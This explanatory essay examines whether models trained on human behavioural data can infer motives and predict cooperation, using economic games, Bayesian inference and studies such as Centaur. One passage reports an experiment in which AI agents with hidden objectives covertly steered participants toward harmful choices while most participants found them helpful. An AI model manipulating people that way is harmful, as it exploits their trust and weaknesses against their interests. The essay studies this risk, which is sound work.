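# Can models trained on human behaviour infer hidden traits and predict long-run cooperation, and does that make manipulation easier?

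## Traits, motives, repeated games and manipulation: the basic terms

Machine-learning models can learn to predict people from behavioural data, meaning records of what people did or wrote, such as choices in experiments, survey answers, posts, clicks and conversations. Social scientists want such models for forecasting and for trying out experiments cheaply. The worry is that a model might also infer what drives a person from their record and predict how they will act over many encounters, and that somebody might then use the prediction to steer them. Research on these possibilities comes from personality psychology, game theory and the study of persuasion, and each field has its own vocabulary.

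### Traits, motives and strategies

A colleague who always helps when asked may be kind, may expect favours back, or may be following a rule, such as "help anyone who has never refused me", without much thought. As long as everyone around her behaves well, an observer can't tell which.

A trait is a lasting difference between people that shows in many situations, such as kindness, agreeableness or risk aversion. Traits can still change. On the higher stability estimates cited in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022), about 65% of adults land in the same third of the population when they retake a trait test a few years later, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

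A motive is what a person is trying to achieve in a given choice, such as getting a favour returned. In *Economic Games*, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) trace motives both to stable dispositions and to goals that the situation brings up, such as concern for one's reputation. They list six social motives. A person may want the largest gain for herself (greed), for the other person (altruism) or for the two together (social welfare). She may also want the smallest gap between their outcomes (fairness), the biggest lead over the other (competitiveness) or the worst result for the other (spite).

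A strategy is a rule that says what a player does after each possible history of a repeated game, including histories that never occur. People with different motives can follow the same strategy. A fair-minded person may help only those who help back, and so may a greedy person who expects to stay in the same office for years.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, a set of tests for models of human behaviour, write behaviour as a conditional probability. Slightly shortened, it is p(y | x, c), the probability of an act y given the person's characteristics x and the situation c. Prediction runs from x to y. Inverse inference runs from y to x, and Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

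p(x | y, c) ∝ p(y | x, c) · p(x)

Here p(x) is how common the characteristic is before any observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all colleagues are kind and half want favours back. Kind colleagues help 90% of the time, and favour-seekers help 80% of the time if the person asking can repay them. Seeing someone help once then raises the probability that they are kind only from 50% to 53%. But if the person asking leaves the firm tomorrow, and favour-seekers help such people only 20% of the time, the same act raises the probability from 50% to 82%. How much we can learn from an act depends heavily on c, and we may learn little from even a large number of records if they come from uninformative situations.

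### Five games

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from economic games, which are short tasks, usually played for real money, in which each player's earnings depend on the players' choices. The typical results below come from the review by Thielmann and colleagues.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. Dictators give 30% on average. Roughly a third give nothing, a third give some but less than half, and a third give half or more.

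The ultimatum game adds a veto to the dictator game. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Offers average about 40%. Responders hardly ever reject offers of 40% or more but almost always reject offers below 10%. The average offer is ten points higher than in the dictator game, probably in large part because proposers fear rejection, so a generous-looking offer is weak evidence of generosity.

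In the trust game, a trustor sends any part of her money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns any part of the tripled amount. Trustors typically send half, and trustees return about 37% of what they receive. Someone who sends $5 would get back around $5.55, so on average trustors gain only slightly by sending money.

In the public goods game, each member of a group privately decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each dollar contributed returns $1.60 to the group but only 40 cents to the contributor, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. Real players contribute roughly 40% of their money on average.

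In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder) sets the payoff at 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The temptation to defect is then described by two numbers, the gain g from defecting on a cooperator and the loss l from cooperating with a defector. The first entry in each cell is the row player's payoff.

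| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −l, 1 + g |
| **Player defects** | 1 + g, −l | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, since 1 + g is greater than 1 and 0 is greater than −l. Yet both players are worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. The standard version also requires g < l + 1, so that one player exploiting the other never produces a larger total payoff than mutual cooperation. On average 47% of players cooperate, but the rate ranges from 5% to 97% across studies. Each rate is for a whole sample, so differences in individual character should largely average out, and much of the range presumably comes from the payoffs, the rules and the kind of people each study recruited.

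### Playing again with the same partner

In a repeated game, a player who defects today can lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow. One complete repeated game with the same partner is called a supergame. Experimenters often let chance decide when it ends. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two rounds at δ = 0.5, four at 0.75 and twenty at 0.95. A random ending keeps players from knowing which round is the last. If they knew, they would have no future cooperation to protect in that round. In the 161 laboratory sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder analysed, δ ranged from 0.125 to 0.95 and was nearly always at least 0.5. Whether cooperation can be worthwhile depends on δ, g and l.

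A few simple strategies appear often in this literature. Always Defect defects in every round. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round.

A tit-for-tat player and a Grim player behave identically with a partner who always cooperates. If the partner defects once by mistake in round six and cooperates again from round seven, the tit-for-tat player defects in round seven and returns to cooperating in round eight, while the Grim player never cooperates again. No model could tell the two players apart from the first five rounds, or from five hundred rounds like them. Predicting long-run cooperation therefore requires records of what people do after something goes wrong, and harmonious relationships contain few of those.

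### Accuracy about a person and accuracy about a population

A model of human behaviour can be accurate in two ways that are easy to confuse. Individual-level accuracy is how closely its predictions match what particular people did. Distributional accuracy is how closely the spread of its predictions matches the spread of behaviour in a population.

Suppose ten dictators have $10 each and give away 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 dollars. One model predicts the mean, $3, for everybody. It is off by only $2 per person on average, but it badly misrepresents the population because it includes nobody who keeps everything and nobody who splits evenly. Another model predicts the right ten amounts but assigns them in reverse order, so it predicts $6 for someone who gave nothing. It matches the distribution exactly but is off by $4 per person on average.

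For such numerical predictions, Huang and colleagues measure individual-level accuracy by this average miss, called the mean absolute error. They measure distribution-level accuracy by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the predictions would have to shift for their spread to match the human one. The model that predicts $3 for everyone scores 2 on both measures. The model with the shuffled answers has a mean absolute error of 4 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.

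Neither model in the example gives useful information about any individual, even though the constant guess has half the error of the other model. A small individual error is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to tell people apart. The error must also be smaller than that of guessing that everyone is average. Real systems can show the same split between distributional and individual accuracy. Among the 20 models that Huang and colleagues tested, Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked 2nd on distributional measures and 18th on individual ones.

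Which level matters depends on the use. A company that shows one advertisement to a million people needs only the overall response, p(y | c), while steering one particular person requires p(y | x, c) with the right x for that person.

### What a correlation means for one person

Studies of traits mostly report correlations. A correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one, and it describes a whole population. It has a fairly plain translation for individuals. If both variables follow a normal distribution, a person who is above the median on the predictor is also above the median on the outcome with probability

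1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0.3 that comes to 59.7%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It is 53% at r = 0.1, 67% at r = 0.5, and only about 80% even at r = 0.8.

To derive the formula above, we measure both variables in standard deviations from their means and write the outcome as r times the predictor plus an independent random part with weight √(1 − r²). If we plot the predictor on one axis and the random part on the other, the cloud of people is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. One line through the centre separates high from low predictors, another separates high from low outcomes, and the angle between them is arccos(r). People with one high and one low score sit in the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. Everyone else is on the same side of both medians, and their share, 1 − arccos(r)/π, equals the formula.

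Mõttus simulated the case of r = 0.25 and got 58.1%, in line with the formula. He warns that even popular textbooks sometimes get this conversion wrong for continuous variables. A common shortcut adds half of r to 50%. At r = 0.3 this would give 65%, which overstates the improvement over chance by about half.

Correlations between 0.15 and 0.25 are the most common in psychology, and values much above 0.3 are rare. Mõttus prefers to split both variables into thirds. Unlike a median split, this shows that a typical trait score predicts a little about people at the extremes and almost nothing about the rest. For example, conscientiousness and job performance correlate at about 0.25. Someone in the top third on conscientiousness therefore has a 43.6% chance of being in the top third on performance. Someone in the middle third has a 34.3% chance of being in the middle third on performance, which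 is barely better than a random guess.

That is weak evidence for judging one person, but it may be enough for someone who deals with large numbers of people. With r = 0.3, guessing whether each of a million people is above or below the median gives about 97,000 more correct guesses than tossing a coin would. A sender can also pick targets. In the same job example, 43.5% of the most conscientious 5% are in the top quarter of performers, against a base rate of 25%. This cut-off misses more than nine in ten of the top performers, which would matter a great deal to an employer but might not to a fraudster who needs only a few promising victims.

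### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means giving people reasons that they can examine and reject. Manipulation means influencing them by exploiting their weaknesses or hiding one's aim. The difference lies in the means, since either can help or harm the person.

Writers distinguish manipulation from persuasion in different ways. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) base the distinction mainly on concealment. They describe persuasion as transparent guidance through argument and ethical appeal, and manipulation as covert influence that has hidden objectives and often exploits biases or emotional vulnerabilities. Other writers do not require secrecy. A guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it, and Sabour and colleagues also include guilt trips among the manipulative tactics in their experiment.

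That experiment comes close to separating the effects of concealment and tactics. The researchers had 233 participants discuss hypothetical decisions with one of three AI agents. One was neutral, one had a hidden objective of pushing a harmful option, and one had the hidden objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. In emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3% with the hidden objective alone and 41.5% with the tactics added. Participants made more harmful switches in the financial scenarios, where the rates for the two manipulative agents were again nearly equal. More than three quarters of the participants who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful. The agent that wasn't given tactics could still have come up with its own, so the similar rates don't show that tactics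 hardly matter.

Personalisation means fitting a message or action to what the sender knows or has inferred about one person, and it may or may not be manipulative. A doctor who adapts their explanation of a vaccination for a patient who dreads needles is personalising, and few would object. A lender who infers from someone's messages that they are desperate, and times an offer for the evening they feel worst, is exploiting a weakness. A harder case is a campaign that has ten true arguments and uses a model to pick the one most likely to persuade each reader. Readers can examine the argument they receive but can't see why it was chosen for them. A definition of manipulation based on hidden aims may classify this case differently from one based on exploited weaknesses.

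## Inferring a person's motives from their choices

Anyone who wants to tailor an offer or argument to a particular person must first work out what that person wants. Economists and psychologists usually infer this from the person's choices, in three steps. They write down a formula for what the person might value, use it to calculate the probability of each possible choice, and then check which version of the formula best explains what the person did.

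### From payoffs to beliefs

In a game with two players, the simplest formula gives every outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the person values it:

utility = own payoff + w × the other player's payoff

The unknown is w, the weight a person puts on the other player's money. A person with w = 0 doesn't care what the other player gets. A person with w = 1 cares about the other player's money as much as their own, and a person with a negative w would pay to make the other player worse off.

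Suppose Anna has two options. Option A gives her $5 and a stranger $1. Option B gives each of them $4. If w = 0, A is worth 5 to her and B is worth 4. If w = 0.5, A is worth 5.5 and B is worth 6.

People don't always take the option they value more, because they misread the question, lose interest or feel torn. The second step allows for this with the softmax rule:

p(B) = e^(U_B/τ) / (e^(U_A/τ) + e^(U_B/τ))

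Here U_A and U_B are the two utilities, and τ, the temperature, sets how random Anna's choices are. When τ is close to zero, she nearly always takes the better option, and when τ is very large, she picks each option about half the time. With τ = 1, she picks B 27% of the time if w = 0 and 62% if w = 0.5.

The third step is to apply Bayes' rule. If an observer thinks the two weights are equally likely and then sees Anna pick B, the probability that w = 0.5 rises from 50% to 0.62/(0.62 + 0.27), or 70%. If she had picked A, it would have fallen to 34%. If B paid both players $2 more than A, kindness would cost Anna nothing, and seeing her pick B would raise the probability only to 52%.

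Real applications consider many weights at once and add more terms. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses an observer with six parameters. Besides the temperature and the weights on the two payoffs, these include a penalty for being behind (envy), a penalty for being ahead (guilt) and an exponent that lets large sums matter more or less than proportionally. The observer starts with a bell-shaped distribution of beliefs for each preference and reweights it after every choice.

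The researchers first tested this on 945 pairs of programmed players. After 24 rounds, the observers' estimates of altruism correlated at 0.89 with the values programmed into the choosers. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.95 for the steadiest third of choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic third. But these choosers followed the kind of formula that the observers assumed, which people may not do, so the simulation mainly shows that the calculation works.

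### A known last round

In a repeated game, even a player who puts no weight on the other player's payoff (w = 0) can cooperate to gain in later rounds. A fixed weight doesn't account for this, so the observer needs a model of how each kind of player behaves at each point in the game.

Suppose two people play a ten-round game, and both know when it ends. Prosocial players care about their partner, while strategic players care only about their own earnings. Both kinds cooperate 90% of the time in the first nine rounds. In the last round, prosocial players cooperate 80% of the time, but strategic players cooperate only 10% of the time because their partner can no longer retaliate.

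An observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a player is prosocial, then sees her cooperate nine times. The probability of this is 0.9⁹ whether or not she is prosocial, so the observer's estimate stays at 50%. It rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, if she also cooperates in round ten, and falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, if she defects.

With the same numbers, a simple extrapolation can go badly wrong. Before round ten, the observer should expect cooperation with a probability of 45%, halfway between 80% and 10%. A model that tracks only how often the player has cooperated so far would predict close to 100%.

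The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. If only one player in five is prosocial, cooperation in the last round raises the observer's belief that a player is prosocial to 67% instead of 89%. If the observer wrongly thinks that strategic players cooperate only 80% of the time in the early rounds, nine rounds of cooperation raise that belief from 50% to 74%, even though they provide no information about the player's motive. More rounds would increase this misplaced confidence. Such mistakes are easy to make, partly because players with the same motive can cooperate at different rates after different experiences with earlier partners.

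### How well people do it

People routinely infer others' motives from their choices, so their performance is a natural benchmark for machines. Stanley and colleagues tested people with a reduced dictator game, in which the chooser picks one of two fixed allocations. They drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games.

In the first experiment, 83 participants watched four programmed characters make choices and then predicted what each would do next. The utilitarian character valued both players' payoffs equally, the selfish one valued only its own, the competitive one wanted to gain while the other player lost, and the masochistic one wanted to lose. Many choices were consistent with more than one character. For example, if an option gave the chooser four points more and the other player two points fewer than the alternative, every character except the masochist took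 it. If it gave the chooser two points fewer and the other player four more, only the utilitarian and the masochist took it.

In a second experiment, people played with each other. Across the experiments, the Bayesian model matched participants' predictions better than the non-Bayesian alternatives did, and better than over 15,000 models that sorted others into a few fixed types. People seem to place each other on continuous scales of selfishness and kindness. However, a model can describe observers' reasoning well even if the observers are often wrong. Participants started with at least one mistaken belief, since they expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers minded being ahead more.

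Stanley and colleagues also found that most people give a stranger's payoff some positive weight but weigh their own about nine times as heavily. That makes the observer's task harder than it was in Anna's example. If her weight is one ninth instead of 0.5, she picks the generous option 34% of the time, compared with 27% if she is wholly selfish. Seeing her pick it once raises the observer's probability that she gives the stranger's payoff some weight only from 50% to 56%. Her motive is also harder to infer because the same two people met repeatedly and some of them swapped roles. Nobody can retaliate within one of these games, but a generous choice could have been made in return for an earlier one.

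Jeroen van Baar, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues at Brown University devised the Social Prediction Game to test whether people can apply what they have learned about someone to a new kind of situation. The Carney Institute for Brain Science describes the task in *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*. Participants predict whether a player will cooperate or defect in a series of games with changing payoffs. Mutual cooperation always pays 10 and mutual defection always pays 5, but the payoffs for defecting on a cooperator and for cooperating with a defector vary, which produces four well-known types of game.

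The players followed fixed rules. A greedy player chose the option with the highest possible payoff, and a risk-averse player chose the option with the better worst case. Both are self-interested and differ only in how they handle uncertainty about the opponent's choice.

| Game | Pay for defecting on a cooperator | Pay for cooperating with a defector | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
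| Harmony game | below 10 | above 5 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Snowdrift game | above 10 | above 5 | defects | cooperates |
| Stag hunt | below 10 | below 5 | cooperates | defects |
| Prisoner's dilemma | above 10 | below 5 | defects | defects |

Both players cooperate in exactly half of the games, so only which games they cooperate in distinguishes them. Neither the prisoner's dilemma, probably the most studied game, nor the harmony game helps distinguish greed from risk aversion.

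In the first study, 150 participants correctly predicted an average of 72% of the choices made by these two kinds of player. They did much better with the greedy player (87%) than with the risk-averse one (56%), and most seem never to have considered risk aversion as a possible motive. The study also included players who followed the reversed rules, which hardly anyone follows in real life. These rules were no more complicated, but participants predicted only 47% of those players' choices correctly. People apparently have strong expectations about which motives others can have, and they learn well only when those expectations fit the player.

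A further study added the Inspection Game, in which the participant became an employer and the player from before became an employee who could work or shirk. The employer could pay for an inspection, which is worthwhile only if the employee is likely to shirk. A greedy employee always shirks, because the best outcome is to be paid for nothing, and a risk-averse one always works. Participants were willing to pay about $20 to inspect the greedy player and $15 to inspect the risk-averse one. They had never seen either player in this situation, so they must have carried over something they had learned about the player's motive. These results concern accuracy about individuals, but the individuals were programmed to behave consistently, and real people's motives would be harder to infer.

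### Language models in the same games

*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, on both games. The best models predicted players with human motives about as accurately as people do, but their accuracy didn't improve over the rounds. In the Inspection Game, the models didn't recognise the player's motive or apply what they had seen of the same player to the new setting.

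The table above shows how a model could predict a player at a human level without learning anything about that player. In the original version of the game, with four rounds of each type, a predictor who always answered as if the player were greedy would be right about the greedy player in all 16 rounds and about the risk-averse player in eight. That averages 75%, slightly more than the human participants managed. High accuracy in this game is therefore poor evidence that someone has inferred a motive, and the flat learning curve and the Inspection Game are much better tests. The language models may have relied on how people generally play such games, which is p(y | c) in the notation of the first section, without working out the particular player's x.

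The results are better for a different task. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also used an Inspection Game, but the model played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that adapted to it. To earn points, the employee has to anticipate what the employer expects. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, earned about as much as the 67 human participants. It also did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at different depths. Newer models may well do better.

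Sohail and colleagues then told three other models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. Earnings rose from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1. The researchers credit better reasoning about the opponent, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the opponent better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so at least those two models must have gained for another reason. The models may have earned more because they switched more often between working and shirking, since groups that switched more also earned more. Adapting to an algorithm's strategy within one game is also a different skill from recognising a person's lasting motive and predicting what that person will do elsewhere.

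If language models know a lot about people in general but are bad at updating on a particular person, one remedy is to do the updating outside the model. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) propose using the language model to suggest what the person might want or believe, and to estimate how likely the observed act would be in each case. Bayes' rule is then used to calculate how probable each possibility is. This could extend the method to situations for which nobody has written down payoffs, although a bad estimate from the language model would distort the conclusion, as with the wrong 80% in the last-round example.

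### Fitting prompts to behaviour

A newer approach uses no explicit utility formula. In *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025) searched for instructions that make a language model choose what a person chose, then examined them for clues about motives. They used seven roles from five games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and compared the model's choices with those of 68,779 people, mostly college students, on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments.

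For each possible choice in a game, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe a character who would make it. The description had to begin with "You are" and was not supposed to mention the game or the choice. The researchers then gave the description to the model as a standing instruction and had it play the game ten times. If the model's most common choice was not the intended one, they told it so and asked for a better description, up to three times. For example, when the intended choice was to give nothing in the dictator game, GPT-4o first described a strategic decision-maker who always seeks the greatest benefit for themselves, and with that instruction it often gave away $1. It then described an uncompromising negotiator who keeps everything possible, and gave nothing. The researchers collected 10,696 descriptions in total.

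Next, they looked for a weighted mixture of descriptions that reproduces the spread of human choices in five populations from earlier dictator games. Matching the students' choices required more descriptions of selfish maximisers, while matching the non-students' choices required more about generosity and fairness. These results concern how accurately the mixture reproduces a population's distribution of choices, and the method doesn't infer individual participants' motives.

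Xie and colleagues see some support for the method in the wording of the descriptions. Those that lead to large gifts contain "generous" and "goodwill", and those that lead to small investments contain "risk" and "cautious", which match motives economists have long suspected. But the model that wrote the descriptions had access to the game and the target, and had presumably been trained on a great deal of behavioural economics. It could have produced these words whether or not they describe people's actual motives. The researchers acknowledge that the motives in the prompts are not guaranteed to match human ones.

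*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping group, replaced the long descriptions with type vectors, which are short numerical profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". The other three traits were fairness, strategic sophistication and trust. With five levels each, the five traits allow 3,125 profiles. The researchers gave the profiles to GPT-4.1, recorded its choices in ten game roles, and compared them with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people on the same platform. Three of the researchers have a stake in the company that runs the platform.

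A mixture of profiles defined only by risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust largely reproduced the spread of choices across the population in most games. However, the researchers chose a new mixture for each game, so this doesn't show that a person's traits stay the same from one game to another.

For each of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, the researchers looked for the single profile that best matched that person's choices. The median error fell from 0.288 without a profile to 0.132 with one trait, or from about 29 points to 13 on a 100-point scale. Adding more traits brought smaller improvements. For 448 people, about a quarter, no profile came within 0.1 on average, even though the researchers picked each person's profile after seeing the choices it had to match.

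Some of the drop from 0.288 to 0.132 has nothing to do with people's motives, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that one trait captures a lot about a person. The researchers also tried placebo traits, such as a preference for the colour orange, the amount of milk someone takes in coffee and an interest in cloud shapes, and even a single placebo trait substantially improved the fit. Without a profile, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so any profile that varies its answers gives the fitting procedure something to choose from. The economic traits still did better than the placebos, and the gap widened as the researchers added more traits.

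As a harder test, the researchers left out one game at a time, found the profile that best fit each person's choices in the other games, and used it to predict their choice in the missing one. Their benchmark was a standard machine-learning model trained on how other people played the missing game. The profiles' predictions had 1.11 times the benchmark's error, compared with 1.43 times for using a randomly selected person's choice and 1.73 times for a uniformly random guess.

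The figure of 1.11 somewhat understates the error to expect in a new game, because the researchers chose the number of traits that gave the lowest error in each game, and somebody predicting a new game wouldn't know which number to choose. The comparison with a random human is also too easy, because a random person's choice is a worse guess than the typical one. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance between two random people is √2 times the average distance between a person and the middle. On that assumption, guessing the typical choice for everyone would score about 1.01, which is better than the type vectors. With the ten dictators from the first section, the ratio is 1.24, and the typical guess would score about 1.15, slightly worse than the type vectors.

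It is unclear whether the profiles predicted anything about individuals beyond what is true of people in general. However, guessing the typical choice requires data on how people play the missing game, and the type vectors work without such data. That could make them useful for forecasting how a population will react to something new. One could test how much they reveal about individuals by giving each person somebody else's profile and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

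Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that a good fit doesn't show that the model captures people's motives and reasoning. The word "altruism" in a prompt may change several things inside the language model at once. They compare the result to factor analysis, a statistical method that can show how many dimensions it takes to describe the data, but not what to call them.

### Why choices alone don't settle the motive

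Some of the difficulty comes from badly chosen games. Suppose someone has $10 and gives away g dollars, up to half. They may care about the other player's payoff with weight w, dislike inequality with weight β, or both:

utility = (10 − g) + w·g − β·(10 − 2g)

Each extra dollar given changes this utility by −1 + w + 2β. The change is −0.4 both for a pure altruist with w = 0.6 and β = 0 and for a person with w = 0 and β = 0.3, who only dislikes unequal outcomes. They will behave identically in every such game, no matter how often they play, because giving away a dollar always helps the other player and narrows the gap. They would choose differently if offered either $5 for each player or $5 for themselves and $8 for the other player. The altruist would pick the second option, and the person who dislikes inequality would pick the first. This is why Stanley and colleagues used so many combinations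 of payoffs.

Other ambiguities remain however many situations we observe. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a basic one in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out which goals, written as a reward for each situation, would make the observed behaviour at least as good as any alternative. Zero reward in every situation always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Many less trivial rewards fit too, so Ng and Russell added their own criteria for choosing among them, such as favouring rewards under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives.

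The softmax rule eliminates the zero solution, since a person who values all options equally would choose at random. But it doesn't fix the scale of the utilities, because doubling them all and also doubling τ leaves every probability the same. Stanley and colleagues had this problem in practice, and their fitting procedure often failed to settle on an answer unless they penalised large parameter values. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, as the relative weights of the motives don't change.

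Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out a more serious problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they go about getting it, but we observe only the behaviour. If we reverse the signs of τ and every utility in the softmax rule, the probabilities are again the same, but the formula now describes a person who wants the opposite of what we thought and tends to pick what they like least. The same behaviour also fits a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they did, or a person who wants nothing and acts from habit.

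A person's choices don't contradict these descriptions, even though nobody believes them of real people. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule them out either. Reversing two signs hardly makes the formula longer, and "She wants to do exactly what she does" may even be simpler than a realistic account with several goals, limited attention and typical mistakes.

Less absurd versions of the problem are common. A man who plays slot machines every Friday may enjoy it and regard his losses as the price of an evening out, or he may want to make money and badly overestimate his chances. He would return next Friday with either motive. But his motive affects what he would do if someone showed him the true odds, and whether a casino that sends him a voucher on Friday afternoon is offering him something he wants or exploiting a mistake. The casino only needs to predict that the voucher will work,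 and a model can learn to do that without identifying his motive.

### Ways to narrow it down

One reply is that we are entitled to make assumptions, because we know a good deal about people before we observe any particular one. For example, they mostly prefer more money to less, and they choose what they like more often than what they hate. These assumptions rule out the reversed signs. The standard method depends on an assumption of this kind, the softmax rule with a positive τ. Such assumptions can still be correct under Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, but they have to come from somewhere other than the observed choices.

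The drawback is that errors in the assumptions produce errors in the inferred motives. The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, and mistakes that leave the player much worse off as rarer than minor ones. If people make systematic mistakes, the method will count them as preferences. Suppose that players choose their gift with a slider that starts in the middle, and some of them don't bother to move it. Those players will appear to care deeply about equality.

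Once we have such assumptions, observing someone in varied situations can help us distinguish altruism from a dislike of inequality, greed from risk aversion, and a prosocial player from a strategic one. Sometimes we can also distinguish goals from mistakes. For example, we can tell the gambler the odds and see whether he stops, though we still have to assume that he understood and believed us, and that his goals stayed the same.

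Observers can also use how long a choice takes. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports an experiment in which people judged how a dictator, the player who decides both players' payoffs, weighs their own payoff against the recipient's. If someone takes a long time to refuse a request, the decision was probably close, while a quick refusal suggests that they never seriously considered helping. A website can record such delays as easily as clicks. Inferring preferences from speed also requires assuming that the delay reflects how close the decision was, because slow people may just be tired or careful.

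Finally, we can ask people for their reasons. The gambler may say that he knows the odds and likes the atmosphere, which we could never learn from a record of his Fridays. But Xie and colleagues turned to prompts partly because people who are asked why they acted often give confused, biased or inconsistent answers. A person may not know their own motive, or may prefer a more flattering one. Some people also have a reason to lie when others will act on the answer. For example, a strategic player who wants her partner to cooperate for nine rounds will say that she is prosocial.

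## Models trained on records of human behaviour, and how well they predict individuals

A behaviour foundation model is a large general model, usually a language model, that researchers train further on behavioural data to predict what people do. Unlike the methods in the previous section, it doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which motives or traits to look for. The model might represent something like a motive internally, but it is trained only to predict behaviour correctly.

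The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

### How Centaur was made

The researchers first collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, about 178 choices per person. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. Many are bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks between slot machines ("bandits") and must learn which one pays best. Binz and colleagues want to improve their coverage of several areas, including economic games and social psychology.

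They then turned each person's session into one long text, starting with the instructions and followed by what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. For example, a line might record that the person pressed B and won three points. Because every task is written as text, one model can learn from both a memory test and a gambling task.

The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. The researchers left these weights alone and added a small number of new ones to each layer. If X is the input to a layer and W is its matrix of original weights, the output becomes

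Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

where α sets how strongly the addition counts. The trick is that L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. Over the whole model, the new weights amount to 0.15% of the original ones, and training them took about five days on a single processor.

During training, the researchers adjusted the new weights to raise the probability the model gave to the choices people made. They ignored its errors on all other words, including the instructions, so it was trained only to predict choices.

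### What the scores mean

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Before each choice, Centaur reads the transcript up to that point, including the same person's earlier choices, and gives a probability to every possible next choice. Its score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

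The table shows the main scores. The percentages are the scores converted back into probabilities with e^(−score), which gives a kind of average of p.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
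| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | no comparison |

In the first row, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The other rows report tests on tasks that differ from its training data. For the second row, the researchers took a task from the training data and replaced its spaceships with magic carpets.

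Much of the large gap in the third row comes from the specialised model's poor performance. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to the most similar training experiment, which had two machines. With three machines, it did hardly better than random guessing, which scores 1.10.

The result in the last row is the least impressive. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If participants had all five and the score covers only their choice of answer, guessing at random would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The extra training improved Centaur's predictions in this new domain, but they may still have been poor.

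Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur predicted behaviour with up to 64% accuracy across a series of experiments. In the original article, the 64% comes from a single game, much like the Social Prediction Game in the previous section, in which Centaur played a participant guessing other players' moves. It correctly guessed 64% of human moves and 35% of an artificial player's moves. The researchers took this gap as a sign of human-likeness, because people also find the artificial player harder to predict. The 64% measures how well a simulated participant plays a guessing game, rather than how often Centaur predicts real participants correctly.

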